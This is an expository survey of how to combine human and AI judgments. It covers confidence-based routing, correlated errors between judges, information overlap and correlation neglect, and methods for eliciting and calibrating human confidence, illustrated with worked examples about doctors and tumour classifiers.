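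Poor calibration can eliminate the whole gain. Suppose the same doctor reports 97% confidence when she is right 85% of the time, and 70% when she is right 55% of the time. The rule now follows her whenever she is sure and whenever both she and the classifier are unsure. Accuracy falls to 80%, the same as the classifier alone.

The rule can also give the wrong answer when the prior is uneven. Suppose one scan in ten shows a tumour, the doctor reports "tumour" with 60% confidence and the classifier outputs "clear" with 80% confidence. The rule selects "clear". But the classifier's 20% chance of a tumour is twice the prior, so both reports are evidence for a tumour. Combining this evidence and counting the prior only once gives a 77% probability of a tumour.

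Payoffs matter too, because the rule selects an answer without giving the combined probability. Suppose the prior is even, the doctor says "tumour" at 70% and the classifier says "clear" at 80%. Someone who adopted the classifier's confidence would put the chance of a tumour at 20% and send the patient home, but combining the reports gives 37%, which justifies a biopsy under the payoffs used earlier.

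Human pairs seem to do something in between. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* compared four ways of merging two people's wagers on a joint answer. All four predicted the pairs' choices equally well, as expected if most of the methods favour the larger wager, but they gave different sizes for the joint bet. The pairs' actual bets were closest to the sum of the two signed wagers, capped at the largest bet allowed. The pairs would have earned significantly more by always betting the maximum.

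Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, tested the rule on 29 real pairs whose members had not been matched for ability. Each pair judged 256 displays and reported confidence in five steps. The rule beat the better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity was at least about 60% of the stronger one's, and did worse than the better member below that. Pairs who made their own joint decisions did about as well as the rule when their members were similar in ability, and better when they were not. They tended to side with the person whose confidence had better predicted being right, which the rule cannot do.

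Koriat had also rescaled everyone's confidence ratings to the same average and spread, so that a habitually confident person's answer would not always be chosen. Bang and colleagues found that rescaling helped similar pairs slightly and hurt dissimilar ones. If one member is more confident on average because she is better at the task, rescaling removes that information.

A person's confidence can be informative on most cases but misleading on the rest. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* explains this with a model in which people sample cues and feel more confident the more their cues agree. When most cues for a case point the wrong way, higher confidence goes with a higher chance of error. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* summarises later experiments by Koriat in which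 pairs still followed confidence in such cases and did worse than individuals.

### Results with newer language models

Yáñez and colleagues chose their Llama models to avoid a teammate so much better that a person might have nothing to add. Xu and colleagues compared lay people with GPT-5-mini, which was far more accurate, and the best confidence rule raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. The accuracy gap explains part of this. Only the model was right on 27.9% of questions and only the people on 8.9%. A router, the rule that decides whose answer to use, should therefore switch to the people's answer only if the evidence favours them by more than three to one. Confidence ratings from lay people and a language model rarely provide such strong evidence, and the routers kept the model's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

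Even on 122 of the questions where the model was least confident, it was right on 37.7%, while the people's majority answer was right on 28.4%. In the fact-checking data of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people were more accurate than the AI on its low-confidence cases, and handing those cases to people helped. Whether this kind of routing helps therefore depends on how people and the AI compare where the AI is unsure, not on how they compare overall.

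A small accuracy gap doesn't guarantee a gain either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Committees of three people without AI help were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so the oracle bound, the accuracy from always picking the right answer when either had it, was 78.0%. Evidence only slightly in the people's favour would have been enough to justify switching from Sonnet's answer to theirs.

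Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of router: following whichever of the human and the model had higher calibrated confidence, handing over to people when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and using logistic regressions on both confidences to predict whether each was right. They tested these in 260 configurations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even the best router for each configuration, picked after seeing the test results, averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model alone. The regressions did not consistently beat following the more confident party.

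This result is poor even though the confidence signals carry some information. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time for Sonnet, 68% for Google's Gemini and 64% for the committees, whose confidence was their level of agreement. But these figures pool all the datasets, so they may partly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets, and a question that is hard for both parties gives no reason to switch. The researchers also fitted each router on all the training data at once but compared it with the better party on each dataset. This puts a router at a disadvantage if it has no information about which party is better at, for example, lie detection. In half of the configurations, the people had also had help from an AI model, which made them less likely to correct the AI's mistakes.

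Shi and colleagues trained probes that read the hidden states of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, and estimators that learned to predict its errors. None of these methods consistently beat the better of the human and the model alone.

People could still add more to a model's accuracy than a second model could. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. A perfect referee choosing between a model's answer and the people's would have scored 78.1% to 79.1% on the test questions, compared with 74.9% when choosing between the two models. The 2022 experiment with photographs found the same ordering, although the correlations here are based on whether answers were right or wrong rather than on hidden scores, and the human side was a committee of three.

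## Correlated errors and shared information

A second judgment helps only when it can correct the first, which it can't do when both are wrong in the same way. The effect of these shared errors is easiest to calculate when the judges estimate a number.

### Two estimates that err together

Suppose a software tool and a doctor each estimate how many millimetres a tumour will grow in a year. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the errors of both follow a bell curve. The tool's errors have standard deviation σ₁, the doctor's have σ₂, and the correlation between them is ρ. An ideal reasoner with a flat prior (no view on the growth before she sees the estimates) takes a weighted average of the two. With the best weights, the variance of her error, which is its average square, is

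V = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If the two judges are equally precise, this simplifies to

V = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Combining two judges' estimates cuts the variance to 0.50 of one judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 0.70 at a correlation of 0.4 and 0.85 at 0.7. Steyvers and colleagues found latent correlations of about 0.4 between a person and a network and about 0.7 between two people. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) develops a more general model that merges whole probability distributions from experts, models or other sources and allows for dependence between them.

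If the doctor is less precise than the tool, the best weight on the doctor's estimate is

w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and the tool's estimate gets the rest. The doctor's weight reaches zero when ρ equals σ₁/σ₂ and is negative above that. Suppose the tool's typical error is 5 mm and the doctor's is 10 mm. At a correlation of 0.5 the doctor's estimate is worthless to someone who has the tool's. At 0.7 its weight is −0.18, so if the tool's estimate is 30 mm and the doctor's is 41 mm, the best combined estimate is 28 mm, lower than both. Whatever misleads both of them, such as a blurred edge, misleads the doctor more. An estimate far above the tool's is therefore a sign that the blur has pushed the tool's estimate up too.

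Negative weights are risky because they depend on knowing the correlation accurately. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weight on the doctor is −0.57, and the combined estimate has a typical error of 3.7 mm. If a researcher used that weight when the real correlation was 0.7, the typical error would be 5.6 mm, and the tool alone would have been more accurate.

### The limit on adding judges

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent judges a group of dependent ones is worth. For J equally precise judges whose errors all have the same correlation with one another, the answer is

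n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

As J grows, n approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Error correlation | 2 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Three independent judges provide more information than any number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.4. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds on the information from dependent judges "remarkably low". Adding a less accurate judge can therefore improve the combined judgment if that judge's errors differ from the group's.

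Judges' estimates can be highly correlated even if the judges never talk to each other. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model each judge as taking a weighted average of the same cues and adding some noise. The judges correlate more when they use similar weights and less when they are noisy, but the correlation between the cues is central. Suppose two doctors estimate growth from a tumour's size and density, which correlate 0.5. One gives size twice the weight of density, and the other does the reverse. If neither adds any noise, their estimates correlate 0.93.

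Broomell and Budescu cite high correlations between real experts: 0.60 among thirteen staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages it would sell, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between opinions, not between errors, and two good judges hold similar opinions partly because both are close to the truth. If two doctors' errors are independent and half as large as the natural variation in growth, their estimates correlate 0.80. A researcher who used 0.80 as the error correlation in Clemen and Winkler's formula would wrongly conclude that the second doctor was nearly useless.

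### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Yes-or-no answers raise the same problem, since two judges who are both right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call *error consistency*. It starts from the share of cases on which two judges are both right or both wrong, c_obs. Two judges with independent errors and accuracies p₁ and p₂ would produce a share of

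c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is the excess over this share, divided by the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means the judges' errors coincide as often as chance predicts, 1 means they always coincide, and a negative value means the errors tend to fall on different cases. In the original pool of 1,000 scans, the classifier was right on 80% and the doctor on 70%, so c_exp is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. They were both right or both wrong on 620 scans, so κ is 0, as expected when errors are independent. If both tend to err on the same hard scans, so that both are right on 620 and both wrong on 120, κ is 0.32. Neither party's accuracy has changed, but the oracle bound has fallen from 94% to 88%.

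Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to existing data from ten people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories. Image-recognition networks sorted the same pictures. Some were cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, κ averaged 0.33 between two people, but was 0.71 between two networks, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, and only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the visual system of primates, was no closer to people than ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks probably recognize objects by different strategies, and that combining several networks may help less than researchers would like.

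Cue-conflict pictures are designed to separate people from networks, and the networks' errors were closer to people's on silhouettes. A low error consistency (κ) also doesn't make a partner useful, because a coin flip has a κ of 0 with any classifier. κ shows how much room the errors leave for correction, but an ideal reasoner still needs a signal, such as confidence, to tell which party to follow on a given case.

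### Measurements with language models

Studies of language models have mostly compared the models with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer, using 349 models in one collection of test results and 71 in another. Agreement was substantial, and higher between more accurate models. Some of it has an obvious cause, such as one model being based on another, but a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

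Error consistency doesn't distinguish between two models that give the same wrong answer and two that give different wrong answers. This matters to anyone using both models, because different answers show that at least one model is wrong, while a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Correlated errors, to which the paper attributes the gap between 84.3% and 98.4%, explain only part of it. A majority vote also gives the weakest model the same weight as the best, whereas an ideal reasoner who knew the models' records would score at least 90.5%. Lucky guesses also inflate the 98.4%,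 which is an oracle bound. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Numerical forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three language models. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, the three together carry about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters.

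Fewer researchers have compared recent models with people, but error consistency (κ) can be calculated from the counts published for two experiments in the previous sections. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet and committees of three people were both right or both wrong on 71.8% of the questions. Chance alone would give 53.8%, so κ is about 0.39. The same calculation gives about 0.26 for GPT-5-mini and the majority answers in Xu and colleagues' data.

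| Pair | Task | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Cue-conflict pictures | 0.33 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | Cue-conflict pictures | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | Cue-conflict pictures | 0.71 |
| Committee of three people and Sonnet | AI safety questions | 0.39 |
| Majority of people and GPT-5-mini | Knowledge, long documents, deception | 0.26 |

The last two values don't show that models have become more like people since 2020, because the tasks are different and a group's answer hides individual members' mistakes. Both experiments also pooled easy and hard sets of questions, which raises κ because everyone does worse on the hard ones.

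### What the AI adds to what the person knows

Error correlations describe the result of shared information without showing where it comes from. Amin and colleagues model the information itself and ask when an AI's recommendation helps the person who receives it. They define the *marginal value* of the AI's information as the amount by which a person's expected loss would fall if she made the best possible use of the AI's signal on top of her own. Real people don't make the best possible use of it, so

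benefit of AI assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty.

The penalty is the loss from her imperfect use of the signal. If this loss exceeds the signal's marginal value, she would have decided better without the AI.

The marginal value of the AI's estimate depends on how much of the AI's information is new to the person using it. Amin and colleagues model a pool of many small, equally informative cues with independent errors. The person averages the cues she has, and the AI averages its own. The *information overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI's estimate rests on 12 cues and a doctor knows 9 of them, the overlap is 75%. For an ideal reasoner, the marginal value rises as the AI improves and falls as the overlap or her own expertise grows.

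*Correlation neglect* means treating two judgments as independent when they rest partly on the same information. Economists have also observed it in experiments. The person in Amin and colleagues' model knows exactly how reliable she and the AI are, but overlooks the information they share. An earlier paper, *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied a decision-maker who knows that experts share information and accounts for it.

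### How an informative AI can make things worse

In Amin and colleagues' rare-disease example, one person in 1,000 has the disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. The chance of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83% after two independent flags. If treating a healthy person is as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, treatment makes sense when the chance of disease is above 50%. In a population of one million, the doctor alone should therefore treat nobody, which leaves 1,000 sick people untreated. With an independent AI, she treats the people whom both flag and makes about 610 errors.

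Now suppose that the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray, and that the AI is as accurate as in the independent case but flags exactly the people the doctor flags. The second flag adds no information, so the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who neglects the correlation believes it is 83% and treats all 10,690 people with two flags, of whom 9,990 are healthy. Counting the 300 sick people whom neither flagged, she makes 10,290 errors, more than ten times as many as without the AI.

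An AI that has new information can also do harm. Suppose a doctor with a flat prior estimates a tumour's growth from 30 cues, with her error variance scaled to 100. The overlap stays at 75% as the AI improves. The next table shows what happens if she ignores the correlation between her errors and the AI's.

| AI's cues | Already known to the doctor | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Marginal value | Penalty |
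|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 250 | 102 | 3 | 5 |
| 24 | 18 | 125 | 93 | 8 | 1 |
| 40 | 30 | 75 | 80 | 25 | 5 |

With the weakest AI, the doctor gives its estimate a weight of 12/42, or 0.29, because she believes the two estimates rest on 42 separate cues. There are only 33, and she counts nine of them twice. The best weight, 0.13, would lower her error variance to 97, but her double counting raises it to 102. With the 24-cue AI, the double counting matters little, and she does better than she or the AI would alone. The strongest AI has all 30 of her cues and ten more, so her best option is to adopt its estimate. She gives it a weight of only 0.57 and does worse than the AI by itself. The same mistake can make her rely on the AI too much or too little, depending on its strength.

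If the 12-cue AI reported only the average of its three new cues, the doctor would be right to treat its estimate as independent, and her error variance would be 91. Even an ideal reasoner could only reach 97 with the 12-cue average, because it mixes the new cues with old ones. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from redundant information.

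### Three patterns as the AI improves

Amin and colleagues derive three patterns, depending on the overlap. The thresholds below are for a case they plot, where the prior is as informative as the doctor's own cues. The AI's strength is its precision (one divided by its error variance) relative to the doctor's, so a strength of 1 means the two are equally precise.

| Overlap | Doctor alone does best | Doctor with AI does best | AI alone does best |
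|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | Strength below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (67%) | Strength below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | Strength below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is below 50%, most of what the AI contributes is new, so even a weak AI improves the doctor's decisions. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes them worse, and the hospital should withhold it until it is strong enough for the new information to outweigh the double counting. At high overlap, the stronger of the doctor and the AI always does better alone than the doctor does with AI, so as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone.

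The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is 75% in this case, but it rises towards 100% as the prior becomes less informative relative to the doctor's cues. With the flat prior of the 30-cue example, there is no high-overlap pattern.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. In their model this result comes entirely from correlation neglect, because an ideal reasoner with the AI's signal never does worse than the AI alone. The result also requires the AI to have enough to learn from. In the low-overlap row, the AI has to be 1.55 times as precise as the doctor before it should decide alone. Much of what a doctor learns by touching a patient, for example, may never be in the AI's data. If all the cues the AI could ever access would make it only 1.2 times as precise, the doctor with AI remains the best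 choice.

### Which conclusions depend on the model

The X-ray example shows that harm is possible without bell curves. The benefit can also be divided into a marginal value and a penalty without them, if the penalty simply means the extra loss from using the signal badly. Amin and colleagues' theorem makes a stronger claim, that the penalty equals an average distance between the person's decision and the best one. That requires a particular family of loss functions, which includes squared error and the logarithmic score but not accuracy or the biopsy costs used earlier.

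The 50% cut-off and the three patterns also assume normal errors, squared loss and a person whose only mistake is to ignore the overlap. A doctor who distrusts the AI as well might do better with the weak AI in the 30-cue example, because halving the 0.29 weight she gives it would bring her close to the best weight of 0.13. The same distrust would make her do worse with the strongest AI.

The model also assumes that the unaided person makes perfect use of her own information. The lens model studies found that real judges weigh the same cues differently from one occasion to the next. An AI that repeats only what a doctor already knows could therefore still help by making her more consistent, a benefit the model leaves out.

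The three patterns describe an AI that improves while the overlap stays fixed. Amin and colleagues show that the overlap stays roughly fixed if the AI picks up cues at random from a stable pool. New sensors or patient records would change the pool, and the overlap would also change if doctors stopped checking things the AI already covers. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real tasks to future work, so a hospital can't yet tell which pattern applies to its doctors.

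## Eliciting and calibrating human confidence

Every method that weights a person's answer by their confidence depends on the quality of the confidence report. A classifier computes its confidence the same way for every case, but a person's report depends on how a researcher asks for it, what the person gains by answering honestly, and what confidence they have recently seen an AI report. A researcher who treats the report as a measurement can work out which of its errors can be corrected.

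### Ways of asking

The easiest way to elicit confidence is to have people choose from a few words. In the experiment on noisy photographs that tested the hidden-score model, people rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. These ratings have no numerical meaning until someone measures how often answers at each level were right. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, did this for each participant, replacing "high", for example, with the share of pictures the participant had classified correctly at that rating. Each rating takes one click, but the researcher needs a set of answers already known to be right or wrong, and the ratings hide any differences in confidence within a level.

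If a person is calibrated, the percentage they give can be used directly as a probability. Participants can choose an answer and rate it between 50% and 100%, or give the probability of one outcome between 0% and 100%. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices used the second format to judge whether white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. People often round to multiples of 5 or 10, and some of the novices used only a few values near the two ends, so the scale is less fine than it looks. Still, a researcher can group percentages into levels afterwards, as Yáñez and colleagues did to fit the hidden-score model, but can't recover a percentage from "medium".

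On a yes-or-no question, one percentage gives a person's full probability distribution, but with more possible answers it doesn't show how they divide the remaining probability. Suppose a classifier gives a picture 90% for bear, 4% for dog and 6% for cat. One person gives 60% for dog, 35% for bear and 5% for cat. Another also gives 60% for dog, but 2% for bear and 38% for cat. If the three animals are equally common and the errors are independent, combining the first person's report with the classifier's gives 92% for bear. Combining the second person's gives 37% for dog, 35% for cat and 28% for bear. A researcher who recorded only each person's label and their confidence in it would have treated the two people alike.

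A full distribution over 16 labels takes 15 numbers per picture, and few people would fill them in carefully for 200 pictures. Asking only for the second most likely label would take less effort and is enough to distinguish the two people in this example.

None of these formats gives people a reason to report what they believe. The blood-cell experiment therefore paid $3 plus a chance of a $4 bonus, and the chance was one minus the participant's average Brier penalty. Someone who is 70% sure of every answer wins the bonus 79% of the time if she reports 70%, and 70% of the time if she claims certainty. Reporting her true confidence pays best, but claiming certainty on every cell costs her only 36 cents on average. Someone who entered 50% for every cell would win 75% of the time, and 77% of the participants won.

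A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly, even if those beliefs are badly calibrated. This may be why neither scoring rules nor feedback on outcomes improved calibration in earlier experiments cited in the blood-cell study.

### Calibration and resolution

Suppose that two doctors are each right on 70% of scans. The first always reports 70% confidence. The second reports 85% confidence on half of the scans and 55% on the rest, and she is right at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second doctor's confidence has *resolution*, because it is higher on the scans she is more likely to get right.

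Pairing the second doctor with the earlier classifier, which is right on 95% of scans when sure and 65% when unsure, raises the benchmark to 85%. With the first doctor, the benchmark stays at 82.5% because her reports add nothing to what the referee already knew about her accuracy.

A third doctor sorts her cases as well as the second but is overconfident, reporting 97% and 70% instead of 85% and 55%. As before, overconfidence lowers the score to 80% when the referee follows the more confident party. A researcher with enough of her past answers can replace each number with the share of answers she got right when she reported it, which brings the score back to 85%. This correction can't help the first doctor, because it would turn every 70% she reports into the same new number, and the referee still wouldn't know which of her answers to trust.

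| Doctor | Reports | Right on | Expected calibration error | Brier penalty | AUC | Following the more confident party | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 50% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Second | 85% or 55% | 85% or 55% | 0 | 0.188 | 68% | 85% | 85% |
| Third | 97% or 70% | 85% or 55% | 13.5 points | 0.206 | 68% | 80% | 85% |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the most common measure. The researcher sorts a person's N answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

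ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The measure ignores resolution, so the first two doctors tie. It is also noisy in small samples. If a bin holds four answers from a perfectly calibrated person who is 70% sure of each, the gap in that bin averages 19 points by chance alone. A simpler index, average confidence minus overall accuracy, lets opposite errors cancel. Someone who reports 85% where she is right 55% of the time, and 55% where she is right 85% of the time, has an index of zero and an ECE of 30 points.

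*AUC*, in this use, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ignores calibration, so the second and third doctors tie. The Brier penalty responds to both, because it equals

uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the person is right (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three doctors). Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. The third doctor's Brier penalty is uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution, or 0.21 + 0.018 − 0.022 = 0.206. You can't tell from the penalty alone which part is responsible, and a formula can repair only reliability.

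Which of two people is more useful can depend on the payoffs, even when both are calibrated and have the same resolution. Suppose two calibrated doctors judge a pool in which half of the scans show a tumour. One gives a 20% chance of a tumour on half of the scans and 80% on the others. The other is certain, and right, on 36% of the scans and gives 50% on the rest. Both have a resolution of 0.09. If a miss loses 2 points and a needless biopsy loses 1, the first doctor loses an average of 0.30 points per scan and the second 0.32. If a miss loses 9 points, the first doctor loses 0.50 and the second still loses 0.32. One calibrated set of reports is at least as good as another for every payoff only if it is a more spread-out version of the other with the same average, a criterion that David Blackwell published in 1951.

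Li and Steyvers modeled how a person's accuracy and AUC together affect a human-AI pair. In their model, the less accurate of two people can be the better partner if her confidence separates right from wrong answers more sharply. In the example, a doctor who always reports the same confidence would have to be right on 75% of scans to be as useful as the second doctor, who is right on 70%. When Li and Steyvers paired the participants in the photograph experiment with 20 versions of the neural networks, people with a higher AUC did form more accurate pairs than equally accurate people with a lower AUC. They seem to have measured each person's calibration on the same pictures they used to score the pair, which somewhat overstates how well the combination performs.

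### Correcting people's own confidence

Correcting reported confidence with a formula works only if a formula also makes the final decision, because a doctor who decides for herself goes by the confidence she feels. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each additional point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds that people would adopt an AI answer that conflicted with their own. After seeing the AI's answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time, although the AI had been right on about 76% of past cases. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without raising their accuracy.

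Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct people's confidence directly. Their online participants judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%, and were told that anyone below 50% might want to switch answers. The AI was a simple statistical model with calibrated confidence, and it was right on 15 of the 20 cases.

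In the first study, with 94 people, those with a higher ECE more often gave a wrong final answer both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Skill may partly explain this, because people who judge incomes badly will make more mistakes in both situations whatever their confidence. Showing the AI's confidence improved neither the participants' calibration nor their accuracy.

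The second study compared three ways of correcting confidence among 241 people who worked without the AI. One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong. Another bet up to 10 coins on each answer. A third practised on 20 extra cases, with feedback after each on whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. All three groups were more accurate than a control group, but only the explanation and practice groups had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). Explaining was also the most mentally demanding. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the explanation and practice groups rated theirs.

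Ma and colleagues suspect that the coins, worth half a cent each, were too small an incentive. The bet was also flawed because a correct answer earned the stake and a wrong one lost it, so anyone more than 50% sure of an answer should have bet all 10 coins. Unlike a strictly proper scoring rule, the bet gave people no reason to distinguish 55% confidence from 95%.

In the third study, 57 people received the practice and feedback before working with the AI, and 60 did not. The feedback group had a lower ECE and, when they disagreed with the AI, more often followed whichever party was more confident. They were less likely to answer wrongly when the AI was right, but not significantly less likely when it was wrong. Their final answers were more accurate than the AI's alone, but the other group's were not.

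Better use of the AI explains little of this. The feedback group was already right on 78% of cases before seeing the AI's answers, compared with 75% for the AI, and did not improve significantly after seeing them. The groups also did not differ significantly in accuracy on cases where their initial answers disagreed with the AI's. The practice probably made people better at judging income, which would also lower their ECE if they had been overconfident and their confidence stayed the same.

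The feedback group also made more mistakes than the other group on the 7 of 20 cases where the AI was either unsure but right or sure but wrong. Following the more confident party improves decisions on average but leads to mistakes in cases like these.

### How the AI's confidence changes the person's

A correction fitted to past answers works only while the person's habits stay the same, and working with an AI can change them. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people made 40 income judgments alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. Their confidence moved towards the AI's during the second stage and stayed closer to it in the third. Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right weakened the effect.

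In the third stage people had no AI confidence to copy, so only a general level of confidence could have persisted. A researcher can correct a shift in that level by fitting a new formula. It would be worse if a person copied the AI's confidence case by case while working with it, because that would erase her own information about which cases she finds hard. Asking for her confidence before showing the AI's avoids this.

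The blood-cell experiment shows that a shift in level can also be useful. The novices first judged 100 cells, with the correct answer after each one. They then judged 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each judgment, and finally judged a new set alone. The AI was the same for everyone and was right on 94% of cells, but three groups saw its predictions in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because the researchers had trained it on people's probability judgments. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% on over 80% of the cells. The third saw only labels.

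Only the cautious probabilities improved the novices' calibration. The reliability score of the group that saw them, where lower is better, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups stayed at about 0.065. When the average person in this group put the chance of a blast at 95%, the real chance was about 73% before seeing the AI and about 83% afterwards. The group's resolution and accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others'.

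The novices had therefore learned to lower their confidence overall, but not which cells deserved less of it. A formula could have made the same correction, so the training adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who knows how the novices' stated confidence relates to their accuracy. It does help a novice who decides alone, or a colleague who takes a novice's 95% at face value. The experiment lasted a single session, so it is unclear whether the effect would persist.

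### Calibrating the AI's confidence to the person's

The AI's confidence can mislead people even when it is calibrated. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated AI confidence, and *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) offers an explanation. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,400 scans either a 10% or a 30% chance of a tumour. Before seeing this number, the doctor is either suspicious of the scan or not.

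| Classifier | Doctor | Scans | Scans with a tumour | Chance of a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | not suspicious | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 10% | suspicious | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 30% | not suspicious | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 30% | suspicious | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated, since 110 of the 1,100 scans it scored 10% and 90 of the 300 it scored 30% show a tumour. But when the doctor is suspicious, a tumour is more likely at a score of 10% than at 30%. This could happen if her suspicion at 10% usually comes from a lump she has felt, while at 30% it often comes from a shadow already reflected in the classifier's score.

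If each right answer earns a point, the best rule is to answer "tumour" only for suspicious scans at 10%. This rule gets 1,220 scans right. A sensible doctor is unlikely to discover it, because it means trusting the classifier's warning less when the warning is stronger. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a rule *monotone* if raising either party's confidence in a tumour never changes the decision from "tumour" to "clear". The best monotone rule here gets 1,200 right. They prove that in infinitely many decision problems like this one, the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is informative, but every monotone rule does worse than the best rule.

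They call the AI's confidence *human-aligned* if the chance of a tumour never falls when both confidences rise or stay the same. Under perfect alignment, some monotone rule is optimal. If the chance can fall by at most α, some monotone rule comes close to the optimum, losing at most 2.5α in accuracy. This bound is loose. In the example, the chance falls by 20 points, so the bound allows a loss of 50 points, but the actual loss is 1.4 points.

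To align a classifier, a researcher can calibrate it separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the classifier would then display 5%, 60%, 25% or 40%, depending on the doctor's first impression. An ideal reasoner who knew the table would gain nothing from these numbers. They help a real doctor because the software has already combined her confidence with its own prediction, so she only has to answer "tumour" when the number is above 50%. The method needs cases with known outcomes at every level of human confidence, which favours a three-point rating over a 100-point slider. The classifier also needs refitting if working with the AI changes the doctor's own confidence.

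Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea on existing data from 471 people who had AI advice when judging paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities. People raised their confidence more when the AI's was higher, as the theory assumes. The AI's confidence was best aligned for the cities, the only task where people with the AI did better than the AI alone. For incomes, where it was worst aligned, people with the AI scored 79.9% and the AI alone scored 80.0%. The four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

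They then varied alignment directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), where 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards and then an AI's calibrated confidence. For the least aligned group, the game biased which cards were visible. If the pile held more red cards than the AI's confidence implied, black cards were four times as likely to appear, which misled people about the pile. When people's first guess was not the best one, the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

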